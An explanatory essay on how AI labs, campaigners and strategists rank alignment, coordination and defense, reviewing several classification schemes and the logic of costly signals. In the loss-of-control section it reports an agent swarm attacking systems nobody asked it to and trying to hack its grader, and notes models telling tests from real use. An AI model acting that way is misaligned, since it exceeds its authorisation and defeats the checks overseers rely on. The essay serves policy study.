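# How AI labs, campaign groups and strategists rank alignment, coordination and defense

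## The three strategies and what it means to put one first

Frontier labs are the few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many people, including some who run these labs, think the arrival of much more capable systems could go very badly. Those who want it to go well disagree about what must come first: making the systems trustworthy (alignment), getting rivals to slow down or accept common limits (coordination), or making society hard to harm (defense).

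### What the labs are building

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose AI as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then perform many kinds of task. Developers feed data through a network of simple processing units rather than writing the rules the system follows. An algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units when the output is wrong. These connection strengths are the model's "weights", and anyone who copies them has copied the model. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is why so few organizations do it.

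The newest models also act as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that they can collaborate with one another and carry out research projects, and that he expects to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" within his lifetime. Some of that research is on AI. In *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Kahn (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI models help to build better AI models, which then help to build the next ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this loop is the main reason progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026.

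There is disagreement about how far the loop has gone. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. The speed of the loop matters to all three strategies because it determines how much time there is to carry them out.

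### Four dangers

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names four catastrophes that a good plan has to avoid. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that now concentrates on AI policy.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Barnett and Scher consider this the default result if companies soon build superintelligence, AI far better than human experts at every kind of mental work, and they think human extinction would probably follow. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. Events in 2026 have made that judgment less reassuring. Amodei describes an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of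 agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines.

Misuse is harm that people do with AI, on purpose or through carelessness. Biological weapons are the usual example. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

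War could start if a state believes a rival is about to gain a decisive military advantage through AI and acts to prevent it. Concentration of power is the danger that a small group uses AI to make its rule permanent. Barnett and Scher call this lock-in and give the example of a stable, global authoritarian regime. An AI system that does exactly what its owners intend doesn't protect against this, since the owners may be the group seeking permanent rule.

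Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low for a project run by the US government, because few people would have access to the technology, but they rate the risks of war, lock-in and loss of control as high. They favor a worldwide halt, which they rate as low on three dangers and in the middle on lock-in. These ratings are the judgments of two people who already prefer one strategy, but they show that choosing a strategy also means deciding which danger to tolerate more of.

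### Alignment, coordination and defense

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behavior in tests has become weaker evidence of good behavior outside them. Alignment researchers change how models learn, examine what happens inside them and look for situations where they misbehave.

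This work looks most urgent to someone who believes that the problem is solvable in the time left. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that AI can be built safely and that the right choices can make the risks very small. In his first essay, he estimates that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capability would greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong. He says he did not favor a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time had little ability to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone, so researchers had little to study. Today's models can do both. If he is right, much alignment research has to wait until fairly capable systems exist, and then has to be done quickly.

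Coordination is agreement among companies and states to slow, limit or stop development. Pacing, a milder form, slows the improvement of frontier models while development continues. A halt is an enforced stop, usually international, that lasts until developers can show that it is safe to continue. Supporters of coordination believe that no amount of safety work is enough if developers are racing. A developer who stops to investigate a warning sign falls behind one who does not, and so, Barnett and Scher argue, racing leaves less room for caution, alignment research and noticing danger.

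Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, treats this as a comparison between how long a slowdown needs to last and how far ahead of China the United States is. His group, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. In the group's view, American companies therefore cannot gain enough time by being careful among themselves, and an international agreement is probably necessary. With Amodei's figure of a year or two, the same comparison looks much less hopeless. Much of their disagreement is about how long alignment will take, which nobody knows.

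They also disagree about whether rivals would keep a bargain. Amodei calls a stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and convince China that the offer of a deal is serious. If China refused and seemed set on racing, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without falling behind.

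Defense means protecting society against harmful AI, whoever builds it. It looks most urgent to people who expect dangerous AI to spread no matter what the leading companies do. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) support that expectation by showing that the same level of performance gets cheaper over time. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took at least $4.6 million of computing. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3. A rule written for a handful of labs would eventually have to cover small firms and even individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues consider both impractical and undesirable. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, make this harder because their developers cannot recall them.

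Bernardi and colleagues assume that an AI capability exists and spreads, and ask where the harm could still be stopped. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to get into the company's files.

- The company can avoid the attack by making the names and addresses of its staff hard to find.
- It can defend against the emails that do arrive by training staff, flagging suspicious messages and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files.
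- It can limit the damage of a successful theft by keeping false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer cannot trust what the thief is selling.

None of this requires the model's developer to cooperate. It does require defenders to keep up with attackers, and the evidence on whether they can is mixed. Barnett and Scher doubt that they can for biological weapons, which seem to them much easier to make than to defend against. In cybersecurity, Bengio and colleagues could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. Bernardi and colleagues themselves present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI models. Kapoor and colleagues give defense a larger role. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they count alignment as only one part of a broad set of defenses. They want resilience, the part they consider most neglected, to become central.

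### Three meanings of "first"

Hardly anyone in this debate wants only one of the three strategies. The dispute is over which should come first, which can mean earliest in time, given the largest share of effort, or favored when two aims conflict. People often switch between these meanings without noticing.

Maria, an invented campaigner, runs an organization of ten people. She wants governments to sign a treaty slowing frontier AI before they do anything else, because she thinks alignment researchers need another ten years. However, seven of her staff help hospitals and water companies prepare for AI-assisted attacks, because donors will pay for that work and a small organization can do it well. Then someone proposes a draft treaty that would ban all experiments on advanced models, including experiments that alignment researchers depend on. Maria opposes the draft, although it would slow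 the labs sooner than any other proposed treaty.

She schedules coordination first, assigns the most staff to defense, and protects alignment when she has to give something up. These choices are consistent, but three observers who each looked at a different one could describe her accurately and still disagree about which strategy she puts first.

Real positions have the same structure. In his September essay, Amodei asks companies to slow down now so that safety work can catch up, which puts a form of coordination early for the sake of alignment. Barnett and Scher want their proposed halt to last until researchers have robust solutions to the technical problems, and they list alignment research among the things that reduce the danger. According to a summary by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), Pachocki says in *An Alien Mind* that alignment is the core problem of AI research and that OpenAI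 cannot manage the risks without international coordination.

The usual labels also mix different meanings of "first". An alignment-first view holds that success depends most on solving alignment, so other measures should serve that aim. This is a claim about which aim takes priority when they conflict. A coordination-first view holds that companies and states must first agree to slow, limit or halt development, because safety work cannot keep up with a race. That is mainly a claim about timing, and Maria could accept it while caring most about alignment. A defense-first view holds that protecting society matters most, regardless of what happens first. Outsiders can read a timetable or count staff fairly easily, but they seldom see two aims conflict, so inferring priorities from conduct requires separate rules.

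### Theories of victory

A priority makes sense only given some idea of where it leads. The research group Convergence Analysis uses "theory of victory" to mean a desired end state and a plausible strategy for reaching it that is specific enough to guide action.

The end state must make the danger of an existential catastrophe from AI negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. Convergence Analysis asks for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. Even a constant 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year would be too high, because the expected time to failure would be only 100 years and the chance of getting through a century unharmed would be about 37 percent (0.99^100). The end state must also leave humanity able to change course later, which rules out a safe but permanent dictatorship.

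A strategy should be plausible, give people something to do, and hold up whether alignment turns out to be hard or easy. A plan in which every major lab voluntarily stops at once is not plausible, and hoping that some technical barrier will block progress gives nobody anything to do. Nuclear deterrence would fail the test of holding up across different futures. It has kept the peace but, by this standard, has not made anyone secure, because it works only as long as the leaders of nuclear powers behave rationally.

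Convergence Analysis examines three candidates without choosing among them. The first is an indefinite international moratorium on AI beyond some threshold. The second is an "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that can stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. The third is a world in which defensive uses of AI stay permanently ahead of offensive ones. Alignment is not a separate candidate. The leviathan depends on it, but aligning one lab's model does not determine what others will build.

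People with different theories of victory can support the same near-term policy, so support for a policy is weak evidence of the end they have in mind. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly better model to improve the next one. Lifland calls this a good first step. His group estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it took effect in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. Both men support the rule, but they disagree about whether a pause and a deal with China should follow.

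The three-pillars model, an earlier way of thinking about the problem, is about how much success is needed in technical alignment, safety-conscious decisions about when to release a system, and coordination among the organizations able to release one. If survival takes 100 points, scores of 33, 33 and 34 would be enough, and so would 90 on one pillar and 5 on each of the others. Some success is needed on every pillar, because even a cheap and complete solution to alignment helps only if the leading developers adopt it. Progress on one pillar can also add points to another. A reliable method of reading an AI system's goals might earn 60 points for alignment and another 60 for release decisions by making them much easier.

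The numbers are only illustrative, but partial substitution means that the most important strategy is not always the best place for the next dollar or recruit. Someone who thinks alignment matters most can reasonably work on a treaty if alignment already has plenty of people and treaties have few. The model has no pillar for defense because it is based on the assumption that releasing a misaligned system of human-level generality would almost certainly kill everyone. Without that assumption, cybersecurity and the ability to detect rogue systems would earn points as well.

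### The main actors

Published schemes divide the participants in this debate differently, but four groups do most of the arguing. The frontier labs, which include Meta and SpaceXAI as well as the three companies already named, build the systems and publish their own accounts of how to do so safely. Campaigners for a halt want governments to stop frontier development, usually by international agreement, until developers can show that it is safe to continue. Writers on defensive acceleration, following Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, want to speed up technologies that favor defenders and do not concentrate power. National-security strategists treat advanced AI as a contest between states. Some propose that the United States gain and keep a commanding lead, and others that rival powers deter one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance.

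## How researchers have already classified the actors

Several groups of researchers have classified the participants in this debate, and they disagree about some of the best-known ones. Anthropic appears in one scheme as a supporter of cooperative development, while in another its chief executive is a source for a scenario in which the United States races to build superintelligence and then controls everyone else's AI. Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers sort people by what they expect AI to do, others by which policies they support, and others by what end state they hope for.

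Maas made an early attempt at a classification in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, the introduction to a survey he had not yet finished. He wanted to distinguish the approaches people were taking and identify their assumptions, so that debates about near-term action would be better informed. He compared the work to drawing a map and said it had similar strengths and pitfalls.

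### Sorting by forecast

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys experts' public statements and groups them by prediction. The doctrines differ mainly on whether superintelligence will arrive soon and whether its makers will be able to control it.

The replacement doctrine is the broadest. Its supporters mostly expect slower progress and think AI will take over many human tasks while leaving separate states, a recognizable economy and the human species in place. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence within years and think its makers will control it. They argue that AI able to automate AI research would turn a small lead into a growing one, until the leader could easily disarm every rival. Supporters of the extinction doctrine expect similarly fast progress but think humanity will lose control of superintelligence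 and then die out or permanently lose its power.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, clearly fits the dominance doctrine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), clearly fits the extinction doctrine, and the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun clearly fits the replacement doctrine. Amadori and colleagues admit that many other experts hold views from more than one doctrine. People who mainly expect dominance often also see a significant chance of catastrophe. Some who expect extinction accept that states will race for dominance, and think the race makes losing control more likely because competitors will cut corners on safety.

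Amadori and colleagues cite Amodei in their discussions of replacement, dominance and extinction. They say that his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* can embody the replacement doctrine, since he describes AI automating most jobs and speeding up science without completely upending the geopolitical order. They also cite the essay for the dominance doctrine, because he hopes democracies can turn superior AI into a lasting advantage. In discussing extinction, they list his estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of disaster, which includes deliberate misuse. The same list includes an 80 percent estimate from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, although they rely on his work to explain dominance.

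Amodei can consider all three outcomes possible without contradicting himself. But classifying people by their forecasts works well only if they are fairly sure what will happen, and many people who run or study frontier labs are not.

The four authors also have a side in the dispute. Amadori and Miotti list their affiliation as ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent superintelligence. Behrens and Alfour list theirs as Conjecture, an AI safety company whose co-founder, Connor Leahy, is one of the paper's sources for the extinction doctrine. The authors present the dominance and extinction doctrines largely in their supporters' words, but in the conclusion they describe people who see AI as an ordinary technological race as "heedless or even dismissive" of superintelligence. LeCun would be unlikely to accept "heedless", since he has argued publicly about superintelligence for years.

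Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, also sort by views of risk, but they include people who reject the whole discussion of superintelligence. They distinguish three groups:

- Existential-risk proponents warn that AI could end humanity.
- Accelerationists want companies to develop AI quickly and with little regulation.
- Critical AI scholars concentrate on harms that are already happening, such as surveillance, exploitation of workers and racial bias.

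Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one text that reads like a manifesto to represent each group. They took *The Problem* from MIRI, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They compared the future that each text describes, which groups win or lose in it, the role of science and technology, and how much choice it leaves to people.

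Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts treat the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy. MIRI expects extinction without global controls, Andreessen expects prosperity if governments leave the market alone, and DAIR expects deeper inequality without resistance from below. Oldenburg and Papyshev call this determinism, which seems too strong, because all of these writers urge people to act and plainly believe that action would change the outcome. The comparison does show that each of them recognizes only one remedy.

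Oldenburg and Papyshev describe their work as a snapshot and leave a comprehensive taxonomy to others. They use only one text per group, so they cannot show how much the members of a group differ, and none of the three texts comes from a frontier lab. A more serious problem for anyone interested in priorities is that Oldenburg and Papyshev describe existential-risk proponents as pushing for both technical alignment research and global containment, which puts people who rank alignment first in the same group as people who rank a treaty first.

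A person's forecast also doesn't show which policies they favor. Among the estimates that Amadori and colleagues list, Yudkowsky puts the chance of extinction above 95 percent. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, puts it at 50 percent. Both figures are alarming, but researchers who classify actors by policy place Yudkowsky's institute and Christiano in different camps.

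### Sorting by policy

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, Convergence Analysis, 2024) compares three strategies found in the literature and in discussions with experts.

- Under Cooperative Development, regulation and international agreements help trustworthy developers stay ahead. These developers build aligned AI and spread it widely, so that many separate systems protect society against misaligned or misused ones. Martin and colleagues name Buterin, Christiano, the researcher Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, as supporters, along with labs such as Anthropic.
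- Under Strategic Advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes over its AI labs, formally or in practice, and tries to reach a dominant position first. Martin and colleagues name Aschenbrenner and the economist Samuel Hammond, and see early signs of the strategy at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.
- Under Global Moratorium, states jointly stop or slow the development of AI above some level of capability, mainly by controlling computing power. The named supporters are MIRI and the campaign group PauseAI.

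Which strategy comes out best depends mainly on two unknowns. One is how hard alignment is. Martin and colleagues call it easy if current training methods will be enough, moderate if success depends on methods that are still experimental, and hard if it needs fundamentally new approaches or is impossible. The other is the time left until transformative AI, which they define as systems that could fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Their preferences look roughly like this:

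| Alignment | Under 5 years left | 5 to 20 years left | Over 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic Advantage, or Global Moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate | Strategic Advantage or Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development with stronger institutions, or Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
| Hard | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

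Cooperative Development needs time because a defense usually works only when much of society has adopted it, while an attacker can act alone as soon as the technology is ready. If time is short and alignment is easy, misuse becomes the larger worry. A single government-backed project could then keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, which favors Strategic Advantage.

If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who wins, because nobody could control what they had built. Martin and colleagues prefer a moratorium in that case, unless enough time remains that researchers might find a new approach without one. They also lean toward a moratorium when alignment is easy but only two or three years are left, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse or for conflict between states.

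They recommend Cooperative Development as the default for people who are unsure. It allows a later switch to either of the other strategies, whereas a country that has started an arms race will find it hard to stop. They also warn that a failed moratorium could be worse than none, because it might slow the most careful developers more than anyone else.

The preferences in the table are judgments, and they apply to someone who would otherwise be indifferent among the three strategies, which Martin and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. Martin and colleagues also assume that all three are feasible, though they consider Cooperative Development the easiest to enact and Global Moratorium the hardest. Someone might also reject Strategic Advantage because they think it would lead to world war, a reason the table does not include.

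People can also move between these classes without changing their values. Someone who thought in 2024 that alignment was easy and that transformative AI would arrive in 2040 belonged with Cooperative Development. If the same person now expects it in 2029, Strategic Advantage or even a moratorium would fit better. In December 2024, Martin and colleagues gave 2027 as their example of an extremely short timeline, and 2029 is about as close today.

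The Cooperative Development class is also very wide and includes approaches that distribute power very differently. Buterin's approach relies mainly on private development of defensive technology with little central direction. Under "soft nationalisation", a few favored companies work closely with a government.

Barnett and Scher classify possible worlds into four scenarios by how governments might respond to advanced AI. In Off Switch and Halt, which they favor, states build the means to stop dangerous development and later use them. In the US National Project, the American government races to superintelligence to control AI development everywhere. In Light-Touch, governments leave most decisions to companies, much as they do now. In Threat of Sabotage, states slow one another down by threatening to wreck rival projects. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of loss of control and misuse as high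 under Light-Touch. Under Threat of Sabotage, they rate the risk of misuse as low but the risk of war as high.

A person can appear under one of these scenarios without wanting it to happen. Barnett and Scher discuss Buterin's defensive acceleration under Light-Touch because they see it as a proposed remedy for the spread of dangerous models in that scenario. However, they treat the US National Project as a plan that people have proposed, and trace it to stories told by Aschenbrenner and Amodei. They add that earlier accounts of these scenarios are often vague, and acknowledge that they may have misrepresented other people's positions.

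That caution is reasonable. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal 2026 version from Barnett and Scher's own institute, describes defensive acceleration as developing advanced military weapons to defend against adversaries who use AI to do harm. Barnett and Scher had written only of "defense-oriented technologies". A reader who knew Buterin's program only from the *Summary* would think he supported an arms build-up.

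*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, offers a finer division. It describes nine "strategic visions", or high-level views about how to get through the transition to powerful AI. The visions differ in how much governments intervene, how centralized AI development is, and how states relate to one another. BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, a unit in a course on AI governance, maps them on two axes, from private to government control and from centralized to distributed development. An American state project and a joint international one would sit close together on this map, so telling them apart requires the third dimension, relations between states.

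Delaney and colleagues rate each vision on its feasibility and on three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war, and the concentration of power in a small group. They call these ratings subjective. They leave out misuse by terrorists or criminals, which is one of Barnett and Scher's four dangers. This probably affects how favorable defense looks, because many defensive measures address misuse more directly than they address other dangers.

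Delaney and colleagues' most useful step is to compare policies across the visions. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable in almost all of them, but a larger American lead over China is worth less in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power. An actor therefore reveals very little about its strategy by lobbying for better cybersecurity, and more by lobbying to widen the lead. They trace the choice among visions to factual uncertainties, such as how fast AI will progress and how far it will change relations between states. As in Martin and colleagues' work, two people with the same values could choose different visions because they disagree about the facts.

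### Sorting by end state

*AI governance needs a theory of victory* (Katzke and Bullock, 2024) sets out Convergence Analysis's three theories of victory: a moratorium, an AI leviathan and a lasting advantage for defense. The paper connects the moratorium with Yudkowsky and the physicist Anthony Aguirre. It cites Hammond and the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the leviathan, and Buterin on defensive acceleration.

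Katzke and Bullock also worked with Martin to compare Cooperative Development, Strategic Advantage and Global Moratorium. The differences between the two schemes are informative because the same people were considering much the same debate in the same year. Defensive acceleration had its own class when they sorted by end state, but when they and Martin sorted by policy, it became one version of Cooperative Development, alongside Anthropic's approach. Martin and colleagues say that the two sets of categories correspond closely, but that strategies concern what to do now and in the coming years, while theories of victory concern ultimate goals.

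The correspondence between policy and end state is weakest for temporary measures. *A Narrow Path*, a proposal that Martin and colleagues discuss, would halt development for twenty years and then allow it to resume once institutions and science had improved. This policy is clearly a moratorium, but it does not match the end state that Katzke and Bullock call a moratorium, which continues indefinitely. Supporters of a twenty-year halt may want different things to follow it, and classifying them by policy does not capture those differences.

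Sorting by end state has its own weakness, because few actors have said which one they want. Katzke and Bullock ask people working on AI governance to state their preferred theory of victory openly, presumably because many have not. They also doubt that the three theories are rivals, and suggest that defensive acceleration may work better as a complement to another theory, such as a moratorium, than alone.

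### Where Anthropic and Buterin end up

The table below compares the six schemes and shows where each leaves Anthropic, or Amodei as its chief executive, and Buterin.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Classes | Anthropic or Amodei | Buterin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amadori and colleagues | Forecast | Dominance, extinction, replacement | Cited under all three | No placement |
| Oldenburg and Papyshev | View of risk | Existential risk, accelerationism, critical AI scholarship | No placement | No placement |
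| Martin and colleagues | Policy in the coming years | Cooperative Development, Strategic Advantage, Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Barnett and Scher | Response of governments | Off Switch and Halt, US National Project, Light-Touch, Threat of Sabotage | US National Project | Light-Touch |
| Delaney and colleagues | Route through the transition | Nine strategic visions | No placement in the executive summary | No placement in the executive summary |
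| Katzke and Bullock | End state | Moratorium, AI leviathan, defensive acceleration | No placement | Defensive acceleration |

Buterin's position is much the same under each of these labels. He wants more defensive technology. Katzke and Bullock treat this as an end state, while Martin and colleagues treat it as a kind of cooperative policy. Barnett and Scher consider it an inadequate remedy for a world with weak regulation. Amadori and colleagues have no obvious place for him, because someone could support his program while expecting any of several futures.

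Anthropic is harder to explain this way. Cooperative Development and the US National Project are rival policies. Martin and colleagues describe a world in which several developers share the lead, and Barnett and Scher describe one in which a single government dominates. A company could support parts of both, for instance by asking for domestic regulation and a lead over China. In an essay on export controls that Amadori and colleagues quote, Amodei argues that companies in democracies must have better models than companies in China. Whether that makes Anthropic a supporter of a national project depends on why it wants the lead and whether it would give it up in return for an agreement.

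These placements are also out of date. Martin and colleagues published theirs in December 2024, and Barnett and Scher in May 2025. The 2026 conference version of the doctrines paper still relies on Amodei's older essays. All three came before Amodei asked frontier companies to slow down in September 2026. His request may reflect a new priority or the same priority under a shorter forecast, and a classification by policy would not distinguish between them.

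### Which strategies have a class of their own

Of these authors, only Katzke and Bullock clearly give defense its own class. Martin and colleagues include it in Cooperative Development, and Barnett and Scher discuss it under Light-Touch. Neither Amadori and colleagues nor Oldenburg and Papyshev have any class for it.

The existing classifications better cover strategic advantage, the aim of keeping one state or alliance far enough ahead to set the terms for everyone else. Martin and colleagues have a class with that name, and Barnett and Scher have the US National Project. The dominance doctrine is the matching forecast, although someone can expect the first builder of superintelligence to dominate and want to prevent that. Katzke and Bullock's AI leviathan is close, but it could be created by one leader acting alone or by agreement among several actors, so an American bid for supremacy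 and an international enforcement agency could fall into the same class. Oldenburg and Papyshev have no matching class. They mention geopolitical advantage as one of the accelerationists' arguments against regulation, not as a plan for a state to take charge of AI.

None of the five schemes in the table with named classes has a class for alignment. Martin and colleagues treat its difficulty as a fact about the world that helps determine the right strategy. For Amadori and colleagues, the outcome is dominance if researchers solve alignment in time and extinction if they don't. Barnett and Scher want a halt so that researchers have time to work on it. These are sensible ways to treat alignment, since almost everyone in the debate needs some of it. But they make it hard to describe a company that devotes its main effort to alignment and adjusts its view of regulation and rivals accordingly.

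None of the six schemes divides actors exactly into alignment, coordination and defense. The older three-pillars model comes closest, but it has release decisions in place of defense. Dividing actors by alignment, coordination and defense would separate Anthropic and Buterin, whom Martin and colleagues group together, as well as the two kinds of people in Oldenburg and Papyshev's existential-risk group. But it would drop the class for strategic advantage, so a strategist who wants America to win would not fit naturally. Critical AI scholars would not fit either, because they dispute that the debate should be organized around future superintelligence.

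Researchers based all of these placements on what people have written or said, and the same organization writes for different readers. Martin and colleagues cite a checklist from Anthropic under which a developer verifies that its AI is aligned and then hands it to a government, or another more accountable decision-maker, for defensive purposes. Amadori and colleagues cite a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicts that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The checklist suggests that Anthropic would give up control, while the pitch deck, which was written for investors, suggests that it expects to win. Neither group compared these documents with Anthropic's spending, delays or lobbying.

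## When conduct is evidence of a priority

An actor's stated priority is what it says must come first, while its revealed priority is what it seems to put first when its choices require it to give something up. When the two differ, most people trust the conduct, but conduct needs interpreting too. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a critic who writes as CA23 infers that the company's "revealed strategy" is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and then to pause and spend its lead on alignment research. Anthropic's past conduct could support the claim about racing, but the rest is a prediction about a later choice, which past conduct cannot reveal directly.

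The idea of inferring priorities from conduct comes from economics. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces it to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, who wanted to explain consumer demand using only observable choices, without referring to unobservable preferences. The method suits shoppers, who choose often and face known prices. It is harder to apply to AI labs because they make a few very large decisions, and outsiders see only some of what the labs give up.

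### Three premises

Suppose a lab finishes a model and holds it back for two months of testing. An observer concludes that the lab puts safety ahead of speed. This follows only if three things are true:

1. The delay cost the lab something.
2. The lab could have released the model on time.
3. A lab that put speed first would have released it on time.

The premise about cost is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely measure what an actor gave up. A lab that delays a model by two months loses little if it had no spare computing power to serve the model anyway, but a great deal if a rival is about to release a better one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model as very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.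 Still, it is usually enough to know whether the actor gave up a lot compared with what it had at stake.

The absence of a sacrifice is weaker evidence about an organization's priorities than its presence. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) points out that signals of good intent that require large sacrifices may be incompatible with competitive success, so a well-meaning company might be unable to send them.

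A lab may have acted as it did because the law or a shortage of chips left it no alternative, or because it was wrong about its options. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, notes that people sometimes pass over the option they prefer because they falsely believe it is unavailable. A lab that thinks antitrust law forbids it to agree with its rivals on a slowdown will not propose one, however much it wants one. If another lab under the same laws and with similar resources did propose a slowdown, the first lab probably had a choice, although it may not have known it.

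The premise about what a different priority would have recommended is the easiest to get wrong, because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In an example that Beck borrows, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that she loves wasabi will be wrong about what she would choose to eat next. Similarly, a lab that puts speed first might delay a model because it believes that a scandal would bring years of regulation. Hausman thinks that nobody can infer preferences from choices without information about beliefs.

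Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved more generally that observed behavior does not uniquely determine what an agent wants and how it pursues it, even if we choose the simplest explanation. A lab that pursues profit competently could act exactly like one that pursues safety badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer priorities from behavior, observers need some assumptions that do not come from the behavior itself. People make such assumptions about one another every day. With AI labs, it helps a great deal to assume that they are not wildly incompetent and that they roughly believe their own forecasts. Even when a company's statement of its priorities is weak evidence, observers can use its written forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive to work out which acts would serve its priorities.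 Forecasts that the company published before the act are better evidence than explanations it offered afterwards.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is communication that requires no sacrifice from the speaker and commits nobody. Listeners often have good reason to ignore it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes the theory that it can still be informative if speaker and listener want sufficiently similar things, and that reputation or repeated dealings can make it credible. A lab has little reason to lie when it warns a government institute about a flaw they both want to fix, but it has a reason to tell regulators it puts safety first whether or not that is true.

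A costly signal is believable because it requires a sacrifice that an actor without the claimed priority would not make. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders sink costs when they spend resources up front, for instance by mobilizing troops. They tie their hands when they ensure that they will suffer later if they break their word, for instance by making a public promise that voters will hold them to. A lab sinks costs by building an expensive testing facility, and ties its hands by publishing a promise that its own staff could embarrass it for breaking.

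Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds installment costs, which the actor will incur later whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it incurs now but can recover through its later conduct. In his experiments, all four kinds could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. But a credible signal may still be dishonest, because an actor may learn which signals are believed and send those. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) applies the same four mechanisms to AI, including company decisions about releasing language models. It warns that companies may think about these costs differently from governments.

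### How a state could make restraint believable

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this theory to a very hard hypothetical case, in which the United States alone is about to acquire AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of any rival state. A rival might attack first to prevent this. The paper examines how the United States could convince it that an attack is unnecessary.

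Sunk costs are a poor signal here because the state that rivals should fear will give up more for a peaceful reputation than a restrained state will. In an invented example, dominating its rivals is worth 100 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one, and either would lose 30 in a war beforehand. The restrained state will give up as much as 30 to look peaceful and avoid the war. The aggressive state will give up as much as 130, because peace also preserves its chance of dominance. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

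Tied hands work only if breaking the promise brings a penalty at least as large as the gain, which is 100 in this example. Even an aggressive state would then keep its word. Its rivals would be safe but still wouldn't know whether it was aggressive, so a binding commitment can make conduct predictable without revealing a priority. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary political penalties would be nearly large enough. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country needs foreign goodwill less.

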